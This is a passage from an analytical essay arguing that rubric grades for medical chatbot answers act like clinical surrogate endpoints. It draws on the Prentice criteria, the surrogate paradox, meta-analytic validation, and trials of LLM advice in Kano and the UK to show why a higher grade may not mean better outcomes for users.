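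Finally, the treatment can have effects unrelated to the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets consider this the most plausible explanation for most failures. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol treatments, most of them older than statins, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality by 1%. Torcetrapib later became a well-known example. Suppose the chatbot sends the user to hospital, meets every other criterion, and suggests taking aspirin for the pain on the way. Aspirin can make bleeding worse, but the grade won't fall unless the rubric writers thought of that harm and included a criterion for it.

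More than one of these can apply to the same case. Fleming and DeMets mark several for nearly every failure they list, though they call this speculation because nobody fully understood the biology, even in hindsight. They add that a surrogate on the only path to the outcome can still mislead, because noisy measurement can hide a real benefit, and an effect on the surrogate can be too small or too brief to change the outcome. In 1996 they raised the second concern about HIV viral load, since the new drugs lowered it a great deal but only briefly. The FDA later insisted on sustained suppression, which addresses this concern.

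### A grade is a reading of the answer

*Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) defines surrogates as events in the course of a disease that people believe to be precursors of the outcome. HIV viral load fits that definition well because the virus itself does the damage.

A grade isn't part of what happens to the user. If a developer's software changed every grade of 0.4 to 0.9 overnight, users would get the same answers the next morning.

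A viral load result measures the amount of one physical thing, so a large fall means much the same whichever drug produced it. Like a grade, it is only a number, and altering the laboratory report would cure nobody. But a grade adds up many properties of an answer, and no single thing in the world corresponds to the sum. The two bicarbonate answers received the same grade despite recommending very different doses, so a 0.1 rise in the grade does not identify any particular change in what users receive.

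An answer can affect users through its properties, not through its grade. For example, telling someone to go to hospital may well get them there. The grade also has an effect during training, because it changes the model, but that effect reaches users only through the answers the changed model writes.

It therefore makes more sense to trace a path to the real outcome from each criterion than from the grade. The table does this for four criteria, two from HealthBench and two from the bicarbonate rubric.

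| Criterion | Points | What would have to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | 7 | The user stops asking for antibiotics for a cold |
| Recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed one | −8 | The user takes the double dose and may bleed |
| Explains why the first bicarbonate correction is partial | 4 | The doctor is less tempted to give the full amount at once |
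| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Probably nothing, since the doctor supplied them, unless it makes the dose more accurate |

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, want medical benchmarks to meet the same standards as psychological tests, which measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. They propose, among other things, matching a benchmark's written cases to real patients' records and checking whether models that do well on the cases also do well on the records. Hospitals have the data, and this check would be a real improvement on trusting exam questions. But it still tests whether the model gets the diagnosis right, which is step 2 in the headache example, with more realistic patients.

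### Advice to health workers in Kano

Two experiments from 2026 tracked what happened after an AI gave advice. In the first, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues gave a language model to community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and are often the main providers of care in understaffed public clinics.

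For each patient, the health worker drafted a care plan, received the model's comments and then wrote a revised plan. Neither plan was used in the patient's care, and a physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient separately. That evening or the next day, the same physician rated the two plans in random order, without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, to check the plans against test results as well as the physician's opinion.

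The researchers collected 660 visits between January and May 2025. A software error initially showed physicians the unassisted plan first every time, so the ratings come only from the 491 visits after the fix. Of those, 450 had complete data.

The health workers liked the advice. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them give better care. Three academic physicians from a university and teaching hospital in Kano also liked the advice. They reviewed 59 cases from the written notes and test results, with two reviewers for each case. The table shows the change in percentage points from the unassisted to the assisted plans.

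| Rating | Academic physicians, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 | On-site physicians, 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 | −1.8 |
| Could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 |
| Less harmful than the other plan | +25.4 | −7.1 | +2.8 |

All four academic results are statistically significant, but none of the on-site results is. The on-site figures are imprecise because they cover only 59 patients. The two groups differ little on long-term harm and most clearly on which plan was better overall. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans, so the academic ratings don't show how much the model helped the average patient.

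On-site physicians found an error in about 64% of the unassisted plans. The advice reduced missing medications by 2.5 points and missing care instructions by 2.2 points, but it also added tests that the physicians thought useless.

The laboratory results were mixed as well. Health workers improved by ordering fewer malaria tests for people who didn't have malaria. They also ordered 27 more anaemia tests, which found one case. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so 27 tests given at random would have found about three. Fifteen extra urine tests also found one case. Detection did not measurably improve for any of the three conditions, and neither did the match between condition and treatment.

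For one patient, the model recommended confirming a positive malaria test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the mistake appears to have been harmless. A grader reading the model's advice would have had no reason to mark it down.

Abaluck and colleagues also found that the model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good ones.

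Much of the extra improvement that the academic physicians saw came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's advice changed these patients' care, and the academic physicians gave more credit for that than the on-site physicians did. They may have been right, since lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. The on-site physicians may have thought that the patient had come about something else or would not keep taking the pills. The model's instructions also classed high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. So the physicians disagreed partly about which outcome the plan should aim for, and better grading can't settle that.

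The on-site physicians were fallible too, and ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients who turned out to be anaemic. Their ratings are also a surrogate, though informed by having met the patient. Not everyone who judges from paper is too generous. When GPT-5 assessed the harm in place of the on-site physicians, it found possible short-term harm in 96% of the unassisted plans, but almost no improvement from the advice.

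In this experiment, experts who read the notes saw a clear improvement in cases where the physicians who had examined the patients did not. The experiment can't show whether anyone would have recovered faster, because no one treated patients on the model's advice. No one trained the model on a rubric either.

### People asking about symptoms

In the second experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written medical scenarios, one of which described a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Participants had to choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was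 mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because users left out important details, which were missing from the first message in 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct 39% of the time, so users had hardly filtered the suggestions.

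The models were partly at fault. When two users described the haemorrhage in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The drop from 95% to 34% is a little misleading. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was right, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. More importantly, a person with a bleed around the brain needs to get to hospital, whether or not they can name the condition. On the choice of what to do, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and their users at most 44.2%, which is a much smaller gap. Users still did only about as well on this as the control group, which is disappointing given how well the models had done on medical exams.

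The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. As in Kano, nobody had trained or chosen a model by its rubric grade for the experiment. But Bean and colleagues did compare their results with multiple-choice exam questions on the same conditions, and found that models could score above 80% while the people using them scored below 20%.

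### What a benchmark takes for granted

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) use Bean's data to ask how much of this gap a better benchmark could close. They distinguish task assumptions from outcome assumptions. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that users will describe their symptoms as fully as a doctor would, and developers can check them by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation, for example that users will act on the advice, and checking them requires data on what people do.

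They then divide the gap between performance on the benchmark, $R_B$, and performance in use, $R_D$, into a part $\Gamma_a$ for each assumption $a$:

$$R_D - R_B = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

When Raman and colleagues replace the doctors' descriptions with ones written by participants, the score falls from 95% to 83%. Allowing a conversation of several messages lowers it to 64%. The participants' own final answers were right 34% of the time. The wording therefore accounts for 12 points, the conversation for 19, and what the paper calls decision mediation, where the user rather than the model makes the final choice, for 30. Changing the order of the first two steps would change their shares but not their total of 31.

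A shorter article, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), describes the last 30 points as something no benchmark can observe. That seems too strong, because the 30 points are what remained after the first two steps, and some of that loss may come from how the models wrote. A user who gets three possible conditions in one paragraph, one of them correct, has a harder choice than a user who gets a single clear instruction. A rubric can reward the clear instruction but can't establish that people follow it.

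Raman and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers publish a card listing such assumptions, so that anyone planning to use a model can see which ones fail in their setting. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards help, and their breakdown rests on a single experiment. But a developer could fill in a similar card for a rubric in an hour.

### Can a rubric include what users do?

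A supporter of rubrics could reasonably answer these objections by adding criteria. One could reward asking about symptoms that users leave out, and another could reward putting the main point first so that users don't overlook it. These criteria would give credit to the short question about the headache, and they address failures that occurred in Bean's transcripts. But whoever writes them has to guess what helps. For example, naming one condition firmly might get more users to act, including users who don't have that condition.

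Developers could instead have a second model play the user, and grade how the conversation ends. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios from real people. On choosing what to do, their performance across scenarios was only weakly related to that of real people. The test used one prompt and one old model. A simulator built from real conversations might do better, but somebody would have to compare it with real users to find out.

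The remaining option is to follow up real users, for instance by asking the next day whether they went to hospital. Medicine has similar measures for treatments that aren't drugs. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* gives the example of a programme to improve people's diets, where researchers might measure how much fruit and vegetables people eat instead of counting heart attacks. Such a measure is still a surrogate, but it is closer to the health outcome than any property of an answer. It would reveal rubric criteria that don't affect what users do, as well as benefits that the rubric missed. It would not detect harm that takes months to appear, and the users who reply may not be typical.

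The Kano experiment suggests that even this may not be enough. The academic physicians there graded the plans that health workers wrote after reading the model's advice, not the advice itself. Their ratings therefore already reflected one step in the use of the advice, but the academic physicians still disagreed with the physicians who had met the patients.

Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing with people than it may appear. Bean's team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid participants about £3,000 in total. The study provided evidence about steps 1 to 3 of the headache path and recorded what participants said they intended to do at step 4. Finding out who actually goes to hospital, and what happens to them there, would take longer and cost more.

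## Why correlation with the outcome is not enough

The usual evidence for a rubric is that a grader's verdicts on single answers match experts' verdicts. On HealthBench, for example, OpenAI's grader mostly matches physicians. Suppose a developer followed up users who had asked about sudden headaches and found that those who got higher-graded answers reached hospital in time more often. That would be much better evidence than agreement with experts.

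A correlation between grades and outcomes might not justify switching to a model that earns higher grades, because the correlation comes from comparing answers, while the developer has to choose between models. Similarly, extra heartbeats and CD4 counts both predicted which patients would do badly, but neither showed whether encainide or early zidovudine would help them.

### Prentice's criteria

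In the late 1980s, researchers tended to define a surrogate as a measure closely enough related to the true outcome to replace it. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment changes the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment changes the true outcome.

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out his approach as four criteria. $Z$ is the treatment (drug or placebo, new model or old), $S$ is the surrogate and $T$ is the true outcome. The expression $f(T \mid S)$ means the distribution of outcomes among people with a given value of the surrogate.

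| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the outcome | $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ |
| The treatment changes the surrogate | $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ |
| Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome | $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ |

The individual-level association is only the third row. The last row, the independence condition, is what Prentice added and what most of the later argument is about. For an outcome that either happens ($T = 1$) or doesn't, its role follows from a basic rule of probability:

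$$P(T=1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z)\, P(S=s \mid Z)$$

The treatment appears twice on the right-hand side because it can change both how people with a given surrogate value fare and how many people have that value. The independence condition removes the treatment from the first factor, so the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing the surrogate. For a rubric with a pass mark, this means that an answer's benefit or harm to users must depend only on whether it passes or fails, not on which model wrote it.

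Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how hard it is to find a valid surrogate endpoint. Researchers wanted to judge mammography programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. The pass mark on a rubric has the same problem. If one model's failures are harmless omissions and another's are dangerous errors, a count of failures will not compare the models fairly.

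The condition also applies only to the treatments under comparison. Prentice's example is smoking, which might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of two educational programmes, but not in a trial of a drug meant to prevent lung cancer among people who keep smoking. A rubric could similarly be a fair surrogate for comparing two prompts but a poor one for comparing two models.

Buyse and Molenberghs proved that the four criteria are enough when a surrogate has only two values, such as pass and fail. The criteria are not enough for surrogates with more values, and most rubric grades have many. In their counterexample, the surrogate has three levels, at which the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients. The treatment moves patients from the middle level to the lowest and highest levels. This changes the surrogate but not the outcome rate, which is 56% in both groups, even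 though the independence condition holds exactly.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Data can refute the independence condition but can't prove it, because a small trial will usually fail to find a difference even when one exists. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, encountered this problem in a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The trial followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. From the second year on, 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the cholestyramine group had a heart attack or died of coronary disease.

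They estimated the drug's effect twice, first in the ordinary way and then after adjusting for each man's cholesterol at one year. If the drug worked entirely through cholesterol, the adjusted estimate should be zero. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate shrank from −0.261 to −0.131 after adjustment. The adjusted estimate had a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.134, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and cholesterol passed the test even though half of the estimated effect remained.

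Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of treatment on the outcome, and $\beta_S$ is that effect after adjusting for the surrogate. A perfect surrogate would give a value of 1. They suggested requiring a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.5, or above 0.75 for a stricter standard. The value for cholesterol was 0.50, with an interval from 0.07 to 5.91, which they admitted was too wide to be useful.

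The upper limit can be above 1 because the "proportion" exceeds 1 if adjustment reverses the direction of the effect. It can also be negative. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* uses a later version of the measure and notes that it is undefined when the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

More data help, but the amount needed is large. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of a treatment's effect. If the effect is twice its standard error, which is barely statistically significant, that chance is at best 39%. It rises to 92% when the effect is four times its standard error, which would have required about three and a half times as many men in the cholestyramine trial. Even then, the chance of showing that the surrogate explains three quarters of the effect is about 25%.

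Buyse and Molenberghs found the same instability in a trial of interferon for macular degeneration, an eye disease. They asked whether losing two lines on a reading chart at six months could stand in for losing three lines at a year. Interferon was harmful, by almost the same amount on both measures. At six months, 54% of patients on the drug had lost two lines, compared with 37% on placebo. At a year, 54% had lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. Patients who had lost two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three by the end. Despite this strong association, the estimated proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

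The formula divides by the treatment's effect on the true outcome, which is rarely known precisely when a surrogate is needed. Buyse and Molenberghs also showed that the proportion mixes two quantities, the association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients and the ratio of the treatment's effects on the two. They preferred to report these separately. The 190 patients in the eye trial were enough to establish the individual association, with an odds ratio between 9 and 39 after adjustment for treatment, but the ratio of the two effects could have been anything from 0.20 to 3.15.

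Developers often have correlations but rarely have anything better, because every graded conversation with a known outcome adds to the evidence for a correlation. A thousand such conversations from one A/B test still provide only one comparison between the effect on the grade and the effect on the outcome. A single match between the two effects also proves little. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost any measure the treatment changes can be rescaled until its average effect equals the effect on the outcome. The solution is to test many interventions, which the next section discusses.

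### The surrogate paradox and its three sources

An unreliable surrogate can exaggerate a treatment's benefit, or suggest a benefit when the treatment does harm. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with a "strong" surrogate, meaning that the treatment affects the outcome only through it.

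*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes a version that is easier to run into, in which the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated but the correlation may not be causal. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, an article on eye measurements as possible surrogates for nervous system disease, lists the three questions VanderWeele would ask before trusting a surrogate.

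A treatment may worsen the outcome directly, rather than through its effect on the surrogate. The drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats but also caused fatal heart rhythms. The chatbot that correctly sends a user to hospital but suggests taking aspirin on the way would also cause direct harm.

A surrogate can also correlate with the outcome because something else influences both, which is called confounding. Randomising the treatment doesn't remove it, because the trial doesn't randomise which patients within each group end up with a good surrogate value. Suppose that articulate users describe their symptoms fully and so get long answers that meet many criteria, but that long answers bury the urgent advice. These users would probably have gone to hospital anyway, so higher grades go with better outcomes across users even though length does harm. A new model that writes long answers to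 everyone would then earn higher grades, but fewer people would go to hospital.

A treatment may fail to improve the outcome even if, on average, it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome. This can happen when the treatment improves the surrogate in some people, but the surrogate affects the outcome only in others.

According to the article, researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate if the answer to all three questions is "probably not", though this is a subjective judgment. Rubric developers could probably agree about obvious direct harms. The question about different people is harder to answer by reflection, because no single AI response or grade looks wrong.

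### A worked example

Suppose a health chatbot's answers either pass or fail a rubric. Routine questions make up 60% of its traffic, and those users do equally well whether the answer passes or fails. The other 40% of questions are urgent, and those users do much better when the answer passes. A new version passes far more often on routine questions but less often on urgent ones.

| | Routine questions | Urgent questions | All questions |
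|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Old model passes | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| New model passes | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Good outcome if the answer passes | 80% | 90% | |
| Good outcome if the answer fails | 80% | 40% | |

The overall pass rate rises by 16 points, but the share of conversations with good outcomes falls from 78% to 74%. Under the old model, routine questions contribute 48 good outcomes per 100 conversations (80% of 60). Urgent ones contribute 30, of which 25.2 follow passing answers and 4.8 follow failing ones. Under the new model, routine questions still contribute 48, but urgent ones contribute only 26.

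A developer could not foresee the problem from the correlation between passing and good outcomes. The next table counts 1,000 conversations with each model without separating them by type of question, as if the developer had not recorded the type.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 580 | 740 |
| Good outcomes among them | 492 (85%) | 612 (83%) |
| Answers that fail | 420 | 260 |
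| Good outcomes among them | 288 (69%) | 128 (49%) |
| **All good outcomes** | **780 (78%)** | **740 (74%)** |

Passing predicts a good outcome under both models, and more strongly under the new one, where the gap in good outcomes between passing and failing answers is 33 points instead of 16. Passing also improves outcomes, since 84% would be good if every answer passed, compared with 64% if every answer failed. The whole difference comes from urgent questions. Both models affect users only through whether their answers pass, so passing is a strong surrogate of the kind Chen and colleagues discuss. All these figures would be the same even if experts agreed with the grader on every answer.

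However, the independence condition fails. Among failing answers, 69% of outcomes are good under the old model and 49% under the new one. Urgent questions account for 29% of the old model's failures but 77% of the new model's, so a fail now predicts a much worse outcome. Adjusting for passing widens the new model's deficit instead of explaining it. If the new model passed only as often as the old one but kept its own outcome rates for passes and fails, it would trail by about 9.4 points instead of 4. The proportion explained is then roughly −130%, which is hard to interpret but not reassuring.

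A developer can see all this only with joint data, which link the model version, grade and outcome of each conversation. With 200 conversations per model, the 20-point gap among failing answers would typically be a little over twice its standard error, while the 4-point fall in good outcomes would be smaller than its standard error and could easily be mistaken for chance. The developer would therefore find out that the rubric is misleading well before establishing that the new model is worse. Smaller violations would take more data to detect, and a developer who tests many subgroups will find some gaps by chance.

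### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, which it takes from Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. Applied to two models, with $Z = 0$ for the old one and $Z = 1$ for the new, they are:

- **Better grades go with better outcomes.** $P(T > t \mid S = s, Z)$ rises with $s$.
- **Grades rise across the whole range.** $P(S > s \mid Z=1) \geq P(S > s \mid Z=0)$ for every $s$.
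- **Outcomes are no worse at the same grade.** $P(T > t \mid S=s, Z=1) \geq P(T > t \mid S=s, Z=0)$ for every $s$.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar set of conditions from Wu and colleagues. These conditions use average outcomes and require better grades to go with better outcomes under only one of the two treatments. The same-grade condition is weaker than Prentice's independence condition because it allows the new model to do better than expected from its grade.

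If the old model in the worked example had the new model's pass rate but kept its own rates of good outcomes for passing and failing answers, its overall rate of good outcomes would rise from 78% to 80.6%. The conditions on grades guarantee that this change can't lower the overall rate. Replacing the old model's rates for passing and failing answers with the new model's then lowers the overall rate to 74%. Only the same-grade condition could have prevented this drop, and the example violates it for both passing and failing answers.

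For AI outputs, checking whether grades rise across the whole range is easy because it needs no outcome data, but it does require looking at more than the average grade. Suppose answers graded 0, 0.5 and 1 lead to good outcomes 20%, 70% and 80% of the time. A model that always scores 0.5 has good outcomes 70% of the time. One that scores 0 on 45% of questions and 1 on the rest has a higher average grade, 0.55, but good outcomes only 53% of the time. Developers can also run both models on the same question and see which questions went from pass to fail, whereas doctors can't give a patient the drug and the placebo at once.

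One follow-up study of the current model can show whether better grades go with better outcomes, but confounding could still produce that association. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the point that adjusting for a surrogate in the analysis is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. Nobody can set a patient's tumour size at random, but a developer can add or remove the sentence in an answer that satisfies a criterion and randomly choose which version each user gets. This experiment tests the effect of the wording itself, although the edit may also change other things, such as length. Withholding advice that is plainly needed would be wrong, but the experiment is feasible for a criterion whose value is doubtful.

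The same-grade condition is the hard one to check because it concerns outcomes under the new model. By the time enough outcomes have come in to check it, the developer could often compare them directly. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) derives conditions that involve only observed data, but before release there are no outcomes to observe. Anyone relying on the grade at that point is assuming that the relationship between grades and outcomes carries over from earlier models.

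It helps to know how wrong that assumption would have to be to erase the benefit. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) mentions work by Hsiao and colleagues on the paradox when such assumptions fail by a controlled amount. A developer can do a rough version of this analysis by hand. In the example, the pass rate rose by 16 points, and under the old model passing answers had outcomes about 16 points better than failing ones. The predicted gain is therefore 16% of 16 points, or 2.6 points. If outcomes at the same pass status are more than 2.6 points worse on average under the new model, the benefit is gone.

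Recording the type of question would have solved the problem in the example. Within each type, routine or urgent, outcomes depend only on whether the answer passes, so the independence condition holds. The old model's outcomes by type, combined with the new model's pass rates by type, predict 74% exactly. The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues is a general form of this method. It predicts the outcome from the surrogate and facts known before treatment. Margueritte and colleagues describe the index but consider it unsuitable as an endpoint in drug trials, partly because a company could use those facts to manipulate the result. That risk matters less to a developer deciding privately whether to release a model. The bigger difficulty is knowing what to record. Urgency is an obvious choice for health questions, but whether the user has a car, or someone at home to ask, may matter as much.

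Even when the conditions hold, they protect users only on average. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which Prentice's independence condition holds, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate value harms nobody. The treatment still leaves 23.5% of people worse off, but it leaves 26.5% better off, so good outcomes rise by 3 percentage points. Their real-life parallel is warfarin, which prevents strokes in many patients and causes fatal bleeding in a few. An A/B test of a chatbot with those numbers would show the 3-point gain but not the share of users left worse off, because each user sees only one version.

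## Testing whether gains in the surrogate predict gains in the outcome

Medicine's strongest test of a surrogate combines many trials. For each trial, researchers estimate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome, then plot one effect against the other. If the points lie close to a line, they can use a new drug's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome.

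### One point per trial

Daniels and Hughes published a statistical model for such plots in 1997, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues published another in 2000. In *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (2026), Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues rank this evidence highest, followed by association within patients and then biological plausibility. They wrote the guidance for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, for use by agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for.

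Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets out the second model. For patient $j$ in trial $i$:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}$$

$$T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

$Z_{ij}$ is 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 if not. In trial $i$, the treatment changes the surrogate by $\alpha_i$ and the outcome by $\beta_i$. The $\varepsilon$ terms are the patient's differences from the group average.

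The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between the two $\varepsilon$ terms. It measures how well a patient's surrogate value predicts that patient's outcome, among people on the same treatment. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in $\beta$ across trials that $\alpha$ explains:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2}{\text{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\text{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

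A value of 1 means that every trial falls exactly on the line. A fuller version of the measure also uses the surrogate's average in each trial's control group. Daniels and Hughes instead look at the line's slope and intercept and the scatter of trials around the line. The intercept matters because if it isn't zero, the line predicts a change in the outcome even for a drug that doesn't change the surrogate.

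Molenberghs gives these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Disease | Surrogate | True outcome | Trial-level R-squared | Individual-level R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Vision at 6 months | Vision at 1 year | 0.69 (0.52–0.86) | 0.48 (0.38–0.59) |
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Progression-free survival | Survival | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) | 0.89 (0.87–0.90) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | Survival | 0.57 (0.41–0.72) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |

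Progression-free survival was a much better surrogate in ovarian cancer than in colorectal cancer, which is why the FDA accepts surrogates disease by disease. The figures also depend on the method of analysis. A different method gave 0.82 and 0.85 on two colorectal datasets, with intervals starting at 0.40 and 0.53.

The first row is the interferon trial from the previous section, in which the proportion of the effect explained was too uncertain to use. Molenberghs gets a usable answer from the same 190 patients by treating each of the 36 centres as a small trial. But every centre tested the same drug, so the result is weak evidence about other drugs. When he reduces both measures of vision to yes or no, the trial-level R-squared drops to 0.38.

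How high the value should be is disputed. Bujkiewicz and colleagues found only one payment agency, Germany's IQWiG, that sets a numerical minimum for the correlation. Guidance for NICE, its counterpart in England, suggests looking at the predictions and their uncertainty instead. That seems wiser, because R-squared makes a surrogate look more predictive than it is. Even with unlimited data, the variance left in a prediction for a new trial is $(1 - R^2_{\text{trial}})$ times the variance of $\beta$. When $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0.57, the standard deviation of the new drug's effect is still 66% of what it would be without measuring the surrogate, and when it is 0.94, the figure is 24%.

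Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect in 2006 as a way to make decisions from the plot. Researchers draw the line through the trials and a band around it that shows how far a new trial's result might fall from the line. The threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate at which the whole band lies on the side of benefit. A weak relationship or a small set of trials widens the band and raises the threshold, sometimes beyond anything a drug could achieve. Molenberghs distinguishes versions of the threshold by whether they allow for error in the past trials, in the new trial, or in neither. If the threshold allows for error in the new trial, a company running a small trial needs a bigger effect on the surrogate than one running a huge trial.

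### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

Researchers have applied this test in myeloma, to a surrogate that regulators recently accepted. Trials in this cancer have become very slow because newly diagnosed patients now go more than four years before the disease progresses, according to *Leveraging AI to Evaluate Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint Surrogacy in Multiple Myeloma* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In some trials nearly everyone responds in both arms, so response rates no longer show which treatment is better.

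Minimal residual disease is a finer measure. A patient counts as negative if a sensitive test finds no more than one cancer cell among 100,000 bone marrow cells. *Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma* describes an analysis by Paiva and colleagues of 15 trials published between 2016 and 2022. Each trial had more than 50 patients per arm and used a test of that sensitivity. The trial-level R-squared between treatment effects on negativity and treatment effects on progression-free survival was 0.70. Earlier analyses had found values from 0.62 to 0.97, but they covered only newly diagnosed patients and included less sensitive tests.

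With fifteen points, the fitted line is fairly imprecise. By the usual formula for a correlation, the 95% interval around an R-squared of 0.70 would run from about 0.3 to 0.9. The evidence from individual patients is stronger, and Ren and colleagues likewise find a strong association among individual patients and a moderate one across trials.

In April 2024 the FDA's cancer drug advisers voted 12 to 0 that minimal residual disease was reasonably likely to predict benefit. That is enough for accelerated approval, but the advisers did not call for the measure to replace progression-free survival.

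Their caution makes sense, partly because the plot's vertical axis is progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate. In BELLINI, venetoclax improved both measures while more patients died. A high R-squared between two surrogates doesn't rule out a harm that neither measures well.

The relationship may also be weaker in people whose cancer has returned, like those in BELLINI. *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025) pooled randomised trials with 15,304 patients. The slope between the effect on negativity and the effect on progression-free survival was −0.35 in newly diagnosed patients but only −0.06 in relapsed patients, and chance could easily explain the smaller slope. If both effects are on logarithmic scales, as is usual, doubling the odds of negativity goes with about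 22% less progression or death in newly diagnosed patients and 4% less in relapsed patients. Paiva's analysis did find the relationship in relapsed disease, though from only six trials.

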